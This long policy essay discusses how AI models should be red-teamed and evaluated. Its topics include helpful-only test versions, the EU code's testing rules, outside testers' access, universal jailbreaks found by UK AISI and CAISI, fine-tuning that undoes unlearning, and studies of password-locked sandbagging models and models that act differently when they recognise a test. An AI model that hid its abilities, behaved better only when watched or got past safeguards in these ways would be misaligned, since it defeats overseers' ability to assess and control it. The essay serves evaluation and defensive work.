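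I wouldn't generalise far from one model, though. Gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain from more of it. The specialist datasets were fairly small, and the scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try to put it back. They acknowledge all of these limits, and any of them could mean a determined attacker would do better.

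The comparison with other open-weight models also overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but didn't do the same to the other models, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them. The paper also points out that if each release is compared only with the last, a series of models could each be slightly more dangerous than the one before and eventually reach a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

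### What the EU code asks for

The EU has written a version of the worst-case argument into its rules for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, which it calls systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow that chapter, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text.

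Appendix 3 sets the requirements for testing before release. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internals and the least protected version, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". The same standard applies to independent outside evaluators. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

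The code is more demanding about elicitation. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computing time per answer, to reduce the risk that testers underestimate the model or that it deceives them. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios, and must give the model at least the tools and software it is likely to have in normal use.

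The 20 business days are only an example, and a developer could justify less. Teams need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the code says that at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Because that period includes design and analysis, it doesn't guarantee outsiders 20 days with the model. The code also gives 20 business days as an example of how long a public call for outside evaluators might stay open.

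Measure 3.5 applies after release, unlike Appendix 3.5, which covers outside testing before release. Under the Commission's text, a developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, "if it exists", and the reasoning of both versions where available. The developer can set stricter security and choose fewer evaluators for the less protected version. It normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one is exempt, as it is from outside testing before release.

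The words "if it exists" leave a gap, because a developer that never makes a helpful-only model has no explicit duty to make one for its testers.

Other parts of the code make this harder to exploit. If the attackers in a risk scenario could fine-tune the refusals away, the testers have to match them. Evaluation teams must have staff who can spot refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited". It's hard to see how anyone could make that comparison honestly for biology with a model that keeps refusing. A developer determined to avoid the work could still argue about what is "appropriate", so it would help if the next edition required a helpful-only version for the most severe risks.

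Bowen and colleagues want a legal requirement of this kind, with government safety agencies receiving the unmitigated models directly.

### What companies report giving outside testers

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published details of the access outsiders had before recent launches. The following table draws on its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which combines company documents with survey answers.

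| Company and model | Least protected version reported | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | "Helpful-only" or base model, no filters | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | "Helpful-only" or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | "Helpful-only" or base model, no filters | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with safety filters off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 |
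| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early or pre-launch snapshots, safeguards not specified | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

The top three rows may look better than they are. The survey puts helpful-only models and base models in one category, so a company that gave testers a raw pretrained model, which is much harder to get good answers from, could report the same thing as a company that had trained a helpful-only version. The survey would be more useful if it separated the two.

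Google DeepMind's testers had the filters around the model switched off, but the model apparently still had its refusal training. If Gemini refused a biology question, they might therefore not have learned whether it could have answered. The entry for Anthropic lists UK AISI and Apollo Research as testers and describes their work on misaligned behaviour. A helpful-only model isn't obviously the right choice for that purpose.

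These are mostly the companies' own accounts. xAI didn't name its testers. Z.ai worked with a Chinese government-affiliated academy on what it called general safety issues, and reported no limits on the number of queries. Still, Bowen and colleagues had found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, so it is probably progress that three companies reported tests without them.

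A newer edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers evidence up to June 2026. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with external testers, but gives it only a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered this edition's survey. xAI, which had reported the longest access in 2025, is not among them.

### Cost, and who could ever reach this version

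I don't find cost a very convincing objection to removing refusals, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford 55 example answers or a short round of extra training, plus the time to check the result. The objection is stronger against Adler's proposal, which needs specialist data and a separate training run for each danger. Given the gpt-oss results, it seems reasonable to remove the refusals first, add good tools, and pay for specialist training where the model is already close to a dangerous level.

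Testers can sometimes learn a lot about a launch model without using a special version that does not refuse. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version of o3 for their hacking comparison because it refused only 0.7% of the tests. Most of their biology tests use harmless questions, such as why an experiment went wrong, which the safety-trained model usually answers.

Testers can't learn everything from a model that does not refuse, however. gpt-oss scored zero on the test about creating a biological threat, which is the test closest to what a government would want to know. A model, like a person, may be good at troubleshooting experiments but bad at planning an attack.

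Making a helpful-only model also creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist, so Bowen and colleagues recommend strong security and restricted access. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, so a developer shouldn't make more copies or share them more widely than the tests require.

The most serious objection to testing a model that does not refuse is that ordinary users will never encounter it. This objection fails for gpt-oss, because anyone with the skill and some computing power can remove the refusals at home. It is stronger for a model that stays on the developer's servers behind several layers of safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reply that these tests still matter for planning, even if it is extremely unlikely that anyone will get past the safeguards.

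I think this reply is right for only some harms. The risk is roughly the chance that someone gets past the safeguards multiplied by the damage they could then do, and testing a helpful-only model helps estimate just the damage. Even a very small chance of an epidemic is worth planning for, but if the worst outcome is some rude poems, the developer can reasonably skip the helpful-only model and spend the money on something else.

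## The case for testing what users will get

To estimate how likely someone is to get past a model's safeguards, testers need a version that has them. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will normally use an app, a website or a programming interface. To get anything useful, they have to get past the model's refusals, the classifiers around it and any monitoring that might get their account closed. If a developer wants to know whether a model is safe to release, its red team should attack all of these together, as an outside attacker would.

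This assumes that the harm will come through the product, which isn't always true. In 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After later tests, OpenAI came to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, so a red team testing those products would probably have missed the danger. Developers need separate tests for the models they run in-house, and the argument for testing what users get applies only to decisions about release.

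### What each layer can catch

OpenAI describes several layers of protection around GPT-6 Astra. The last column of this table follows mostly from what each layer examines.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Requests that the model recognises as dangerous | Requests worded so that the model doesn't recognise them |
| Activation classifiers | Signs in the model's internal state that it may be about to write something harmful | Harm outside the higher-risk uses they cover |
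| Misuse monitor | Restricted biology or hacking help that the model was willing to give | A project split into harmless-looking pieces |
| Misalignment monitor | Actions that the user didn't ask for | Damage that the model does before the monitor steps in |
| Account enforcement | Suspicious patterns over many requests | An attacker's first attempts, or work spread over several accounts |

A user might ask for help with a laboratory procedure in wording innocent enough that the model starts to answer. If the activation classifiers find a worrying pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. A fast classifier also sorts messages by topic and passes anything about biology or hacking to a slower model, which checks the answer against OpenAI's rules and can block it. If the user tries forty variations that each look harmless,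 the account's activity as a whole may still look harmful, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account.

Testing the layers one at a time doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of dangerous requests and a classifier, tested separately, also stops 90%. Together they let through 1% of the requests if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they fail on the same requests.

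OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as "more than the sum of its parts". That may be right, but testers could confirm it only by attacking all the safeguards at once.

Some flaws lie in how a product's layers are connected rather than in any single layer. A developer might build a good classifier and forget to connect it to a new upload button. The classifier and the model would each pass their own tests, but the classifier wouldn't check files uploaded through that button. Someone who tests only the model's weights can't find this flaw, because the upload button isn't part of what they're testing.

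### How the US and UK institutes tested safeguards

Much of the public evidence on this kind of testing comes from two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their early joint work tested models' abilities. In December 2024, UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor published tests of OpenAI's o1 in hacking, biology and software development. The version they tested had trouble using tools, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* doesn't cover safeguards or make claims about how other versions would perform.

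By 2025 the institutes were attacking safeguards too. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in May, both in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off account bans and some safeguards so the testers could examine one part at a time.

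UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI found the end-to-end testing especially useful, which makes sense because testing the model or the classifier alone wouldn't reveal these configuration flaws.

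CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system was built, and then attacked the product after release. It found two security flaws. At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't use them because of other protections. It then found that an attacker could exploit them by also hijacking the agent, and this combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

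A team that had only the weights couldn't have found those two flaws, and a conventional security team might have dismissed them as harmless.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The tests took place before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers had models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and refine it on harder ones. Anthropic also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and direct access to the classifiers' scores, which could show whether a failed attempt had come close.

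Anthropic gives five examples of what the institutes found, but doesn't give a total. The examples include prompt injection, disguised harmful content and an automated system for improving attacks. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. By the time it published, Anthropic had patched the prompt-injection weaknesses but was still using the automated system's latest jailbreak to make improvements.

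These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and neither gives success rates from before and after the fixes. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings, as does NIST (2025), from CAISI's parent agency.

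This work is a slightly odd argument for testing what users get, because the testers had a lot that users don't. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to find. The extra access partly makes up for a lack of time, since a small team has a few months and the public has no deadline. But the results don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need. Someone would have to try the attack from an ordinary account to find that out.

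### The GPT-5.5 safeguards that UK AISI couldn't verify

Even a long red-teaming campaign may end before anyone outside the company has checked the last fix. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long agent tasks. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

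OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. The Decoder reports that the issue was in the deployed version, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* doesn't say where it was.

If the fault was in the product, users may have had weaker safeguards than OpenAI intended. If it was only in the copy given to UK AISI, the product may have been fine, but no outside tester had confirmed this. Either way, UK AISI's evidence covers the safeguards that failed, not the ones meant to replace them. OpenAI could have delayed the launch until UK AISI had a working copy, or asked UK AISI to repeat the attack on the live product and published the result.

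The company's own results don't fill this gap. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), they come from offline tests except where noted.

Outside testers reported on versions of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. SecureBio found that one such version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Readers need both figures to judge the safeguards, because a product that blocked everything would score 100% on the first.

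Four private red-teaming organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. They used a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. This interface is more helpful to testers than an ordinary account, but a flaw in the ChatGPT app itself might not appear in it.

OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The clean result from the four organisations therefore doesn't mean there was nothing to find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested, but the effort needed to find them varies a lot. For certain kinds of request, jailbreaking one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking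 the other. A developer can therefore learn more from a campaign that measures how much effort an attack takes than from one that reports only whether an attack exists.

### When there are several deployed systems

A red team that tests only Claude Fable 5.1 covers what most of Anthropic's customers get, but not Mythos 5.1, the same model with some safeguards relaxed for vetted users. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all now restrict their most cyber-capable configurations to separate groups of users.

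Astra behaves very differently for different customers. OpenAI offers a setting called Daybreak Blue to people and organisations it has approved for defensive security work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a vulnerability is real, but 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams carry out with permission, the completion rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, the model fully completes only 3.5% of requests on a separate test of advanced cyber work.

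Readers can easily mix up these versions. When OpenAI published Astra's exploit-development scores before the launch, it noted that they reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. A reader who combined those scores with the default product's refusal rate would be describing a system that no customer has.

The safeguards also depend on how a customer connects. OpenAI doesn't apply its misalignment monitor to Astra in one of its older programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In a newer interface, OpenAI monitors some requests but can't link them into a single history or pause the conversation automatically.

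Products can also include models and features that a test plan may overlook. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with more parallel computing power, and OpenAI tests it separately only where it thinks the extra power could change the risks or the safeguards needed. With GPT-5.6, ChatGPT lets users easily retry prompts on a less capable model, so a red team that stops at the first block would miss whatever the second model writes. On 29 September 2026, almost four weeks after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A campaign that ended at Astra's launch wouldn't have covered them unless it had tested them in advance.

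No team can test every combination. Attackers can choose how they connect, so it makes sense to start with the weakest configuration that a stranger can reach. For Astra, that means testing a standard account on each of the main interfaces and spending the most time on those where monitoring is least effective. For Anthropic's pair, it means testing Fable.

The vetted version should come next. It has fewer users, and the company knows who they are, but it gives much more help to anyone who gets in. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts belonging to trusted users, and the company requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Testers should find out what an approved account can do and how hard it is to obtain or steal one. Jailbreaking skills won't help much with obtaining or stealing an account, so the campaign may need other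 people for that.

The stricter setting for high-risk accounts is less important to test, because an attacker who finds it too restrictive may be able to open a new account. It would be more useful to test whether OpenAI moves a misbehaving account into that setting quickly enough.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and the software around it. For a model like Astra, readers also need to know the type of account and the interface.

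### Testing just before launch and after it

Just before launch, a developer can still postpone the release or rebuild a classifier, but it may also still be changing the model's weights. After launch, testers can attack the product with its enforcement and response systems running, but Ahmad and colleagues note that users already have it by then.

CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent by testing the released product. OpenAI fixed them within a day of the report, but customers had been using a vulnerable product for at least as long as CAISI took to find the flaws.

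UK AISI's biology testing didn't show whether OpenAI would have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers. Towards the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. That's plausible, but only a live test with bans switched on can settle whether the ban would come in time.

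A live test could measure this. With the agreement of a few people at the company, testers could attack from ordinary accounts that the enforcement staff didn't know about, and count how many attempts they made from each account before it was banned. After each ban, they would have to open another account and continue, as a determined attacker would.

But live testing can't replace testing before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how fast customers can send requests may leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. They worry more that evaluators who must wait for the release can't warn anyone about a dangerous ability beforehand.

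A developer can make the choice less stark by releasing the riskiest capabilities in stages. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue. During the first stage, a red team can attack the more permissive configuration while few people have it, and the developer can delay wider access if the team finds something serious. The early users still bear some risk, and a small group won't behave like everyone who gets access later.

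Developers can also use old conversations to predict how a new model will behave in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. But the estimates cover what the model writes before the outer safeguards act, and the method can't show how an attacker would respond to a refusal.

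Red teaming needs to continue after launch because the public will keep searching for jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it planned to keep automated red teaming running throughout deployment.

### What a blocked request leaves unknown

Charnock and colleagues rightly object that the guardrails on a commercial product can hide the most its model can do, but this often doesn't matter for a decision about release. A user who gets only a blocking notice gets no help, whether or not the model could have answered.

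A developer can also make the blocks more informative by telling testers which layer caused them, as OpenAI did for Astra's private red teams. If a classifier blocked an answer partway through, the testers at least know that the model didn't refuse. They still don't know whether the answer was any good, and a low rate of harmful answers may come from strong safeguards or from a model with limited capabilities.

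The objection has more force when an attack succeeds. Suppose a tester tricks a model into writing twenty pages about a toxin. The pages may be expert guidance or confident nonsense, and a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task it unlocks. To judge the damage, testers need to know how well the model does the task when it has no safeguards to bypass. Anthropic gave the institutes helpful-only models partly so that they could score harmful answers precisely. When OpenAI rates a jailbreak, it first checks how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks, then how much ability the model loses.

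Before a developer relaxes its safeguards, it also needs to know how the model would respond to the requests they block. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it intends to reduce the inconvenience for legitimate users. It also expects Astra's first safeguards to inconvenience users more than it ultimately wants. If OpenAI had only counted blocked requests, it wouldn't know how much dangerous help its models might give once it loosened the safeguards.

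## Whether red teamers need access to the model's internals

All four types of access in OpenAI's white paper let testers send requests and read the replies. None lets them look inside the model or change it. Ahmad and colleagues explain this by saying that deeper access might be useful for other work, including interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model as it runs) and thorough elicitation of a model's abilities. They write that red teaming with the listed types of access helps to assess the risks relevant to deployment, which they connect with the model's capabilities and its system-level mitigations.

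This modest claim leaves open whether queries are enough, but the two halves of the sentence don't fit together very well. Red teamers can supposedly assess capabilities by querying the model, yet thorough elicitation of those same capabilities might benefit from deeper access. If a developer needs to know before launch what its model can do in biology, and queries won't fully show it, then deeper access matters for the launch decision too.

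### Why queries may be enough

Ahmad and colleagues don't argue for the division, but there are good reasons for it. The most obvious is that customers of a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, can usually only query it. If a tester adjusts the model's activations until it describes how to make a nerve agent, the developer learns that the model contains this information. But customers can't adjust the activations, so the result may not correspond to anything that could happen in the product.

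This reason applies to fewer attacks than it seems to, because some attacks require the internals only during the search for them. For example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses a model's gradients to search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a request. Once a tester has found the string, anyone can paste it into a chat window. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) classes this method with attacks through ordinary inputs. When a white-box tester reports a vulnerability, the developer should therefore ask whether an attacker would need the internals to use it, not only whether the tester needed them to find it.

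Looking inside a model also takes time and specialist skill. A virologist who can judge whether a protocol would work usually can't train a classifier on a model's activations. Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, accept that evaluators typically need more time to use it. It's doubtful that Apollo could have done much with gradients in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. Deeper access also makes it easier for a developer's secrets to leak.

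### What each kind of deeper access adds

Fine-tuning can recover abilities that a model has but doesn't show, which saves testers from hunting for the wording that gets a good answer.

Activations let testers look for information that doesn't appear in the model's output. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. A tester might record a model's activations while it makes true and false statements, train the probe to distinguish them, and then run it while the model answers questions about pathogens. If the model answers that it doesn't know how to grow a virus and the probe classifies that answer as false, the tester has a reason to investigate further.

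Gradients show how a small change to the input or the internal state would alter the output, so a tester who wants a forbidden answer can use them to choose changes that move the output towards it, with less guesswork.

Token probabilities, the chances of each possible next word, can save testers from asking the same question thousands of times. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 499 times out of 500, and on the remaining occasion starts its reply with "Sure". A tester who sends the request 500 times has a 37% chance of seeing only refusals. To measure the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, the tester needs about 50,000 replies:

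n = p(1 − p) / s² = (0.002 × 0.998) / 0.0002² ≈ 50,000

Here p is the true rate, s is the standard error and n is the number of replies. If the developer reveals the probability of each possible first word, the tester can read 0.002 from a single query.

The saving is smaller for long answers, because a harmful reply can take too many forms for anyone to add up their probabilities. It is also smaller for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of "Sure" then depends on the reasoning, and the tester still has to sample many chains of reasoning. A reply that starts with "Sure" may also contain nothing dangerous. But the method works well for short answers, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that it could partly make up for a short testing period.

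### Whether tampering predicts ordinary attacks

Che and colleagues tested whether changing a model can reveal how well it would resist ordinary requests. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and used eight "unlearning" methods to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved eight copies for each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then attacked the models in eleven ways, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the weights or the activations.

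The test was a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be useful for weapons. Random guessing would score about 0.25. The table gives results for the original model and for the best copy from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Score with no attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
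| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

A red team that could only query the Representation Rerouting model would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but a team that could tamper with the model recovered nearly all of it. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most robust method, but its model's output was often not fluent.

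For a closed model, it matters more whether tampering results help predict how well attacks through prompts will work, and Che and colleagues found that they do. Models that were vulnerable to tampering tended to be vulnerable to input attacks as well, and three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the input attacks did, and it needed less computation than the best of them. They therefore propose using fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might achieve.

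However, a conservative estimate can be very loose. For the Representation Rerouting model, tampering gave 0.66 and the best input attack gave 0.28. These figures are a rough ceiling and a floor on what users could extract, but a developer who has both still doesn't know where between them next year's jailbreaks will fall. The input attacks that stood in for unforeseen ones were mostly known methods, and a new attack may not resemble them. A small model with no classifiers or monitoring is also very different from a commercial product.

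Still, these results are a reason to consider attacks even when customers couldn't carry them out. If a developer relies on unlearning to keep a closed model safe, fine-tuning the model is a quick way to check whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach.

### Detecting a model that hides its abilities

A model that sandbags can give wrong answers that look exactly like ignorance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to see whether investigators could tell sandbagging from ignorance.

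A red team fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, their scores on at least one test rose by ten percentage points or more, which showed they still had the ability. The other three models performed as well as they could, but the red team was free to give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

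A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

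Access to activations helped, but not reliably. A probe for deception flagged one sandbagger across many of the tests, which made it more effective than reading the model's answers. But the distracting habits of the honest models caused false positives, and the blue team found the probes' results hard to interpret and trust.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbagging models showed their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious weakness when trying to catch a deceptive model, but it matters much less when trying to find out how dangerous a model is before launch, because the developer needs the higher score, whatever caused the lower one.

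Training the models to stop refusing did not remove the sandbagging, so developers that check a helpful-only model only by counting its refusals can miss it. Training on correct answers to a different kind of question didn't work either. Someone has to write a correct answer to the task being tested, which is easy for a multiple-choice test, but for a test about planning a biological attack, they would have to write part of the plan.

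The contest used artificial sandbaggers, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a password may be easier to get around than a model's own reasons for underperforming. They had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, so they couldn't estimate how often each method would work.

Two experiments from 2025 informed the design of Taylor and colleagues' study. Samuel Marks and others ran a blinded game in which teams with different levels of access to a model looked for its hidden objective, and Hofstätter and others studied whether testers could draw out abilities that a model shows only when given a password. Taylor and colleagues let the red team build honest models that would cause false alarms, and these were a large part of why the investigators failed. An outside evaluator of a real model would face the same problem, because real models also behave oddly.

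### Models that recognise a test

A red team can test exactly what users will get and still reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators therefore need to see the model's activations and sometimes alter them.

In a project that Apollo ran with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the reasoning model o3 partway through a task. When they removed passages in which o3 considered the possibility that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with ordinary access couldn't have run either experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

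Reading the reasoning may not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic compared spoken and unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic estimated the unspoken rate at 6.5%. It later found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time using another translation tool. These figures depend a good deal on the tools, because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised.

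Anthropic has also suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same through an interface the company provides, without being given the weights.

This is the hardest case for the white paper's division. Whether a product will deceive its users is clearly relevant to deployment, but a tester who can only read the model's replies may not be able to find out. Apollo would be among the first to receive the access it is asking for, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it also applied the argument to its own work when it discounted Astra's low rates of misbehaviour.

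The argument is weaker for misuse, because test awareness mostly casts doubt on tests that find no problems. If a tester jailbreaks a model and gets working code for a cyberattack, the code works whether or not the model detected signs of a test.

### The case for deeper access in general

Charnock and colleagues go further and argue that deeper access improves dangerous-capability evaluations in general. A tester who can only query a model can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so the results depend heavily on which ones the tester thinks of. They cite a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others for the finding that black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and a tester without access to the internals may find it only by chance. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would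 remain very hard to detect through queries even if the developer handed over the full training dataset.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 report by Bucknall and Trager, examines what access researchers need. Under structured access, a developer offers some deeper access to the model through a controlled interface and keeps the weights on its own servers. This partly addresses the worry about leaks and gives developers an option between providing only a chat window and handing over a copy of the model.

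Casper is an author of the 2024 paper, the tampering experiment and the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so they are not independent sources. But anyone can check the tampering experiment's published numbers, and its results don't depend on who ran it.

The proposal itself has three levels, each of which includes the access in the level before:

| Level | What testers can do | Time | When it might be suitable |
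|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, its snapshots and helpful-only versions; read its raw reasoning; switch classifiers on and off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tune on any data; change how the model picks words; see token probabilities and classifier responses | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | See and change activations and gradients; fine-tune towards any goal; inspect the classifiers directly | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or launch decisions that depend on the results |

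The levels also cover what the developer discloses. At AL1, testers learn the system prompt and which dangerous subjects the training data included. By AL3, they get full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the datasets.

Even AL1 is generous by current standards. It includes nearly everything the white paper lists, several things the paper leaves out, and far more time than most outside testers get. Charnock and colleagues still say AL1 supports only basic assurance. They believe it is the minimum the EU's code requires for frontier models, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today.

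The guidance on when to use AL3 is the weakest part. One suggested condition is that the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation, which should be true of almost any test before release. Charnock and colleagues leave the question of when outside evaluators need deeper access to future work, so they don't really contradict Ahmad and colleagues on this point.

Apollo's post has a more practical rule. A developer's own staff can always look inside the model, so if they used a particular kind of access in their evaluations, outsiders should get something equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about what the access revealed. But a company could avoid giving outsiders deep access by not using it in its own evaluations.

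### How the assumed attacker changes the answer

The white paper's position is strongest when the attacker can only use an app or an ordinary programming interface, because testers with the same access can imitate the attack exactly. Deeper access helps testers search faster and estimate how bad a future jailbreak might be, but they can do useful work without it.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can also change a model without seeing inside it. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. A team that can only prompt the model will miss this attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access wherever users have it. Ideally, testers would first use the service as customers get it, to see whether its checks catch a harmful dataset, and then an unfiltered version,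 to see how harmful the model could become if the checks failed.

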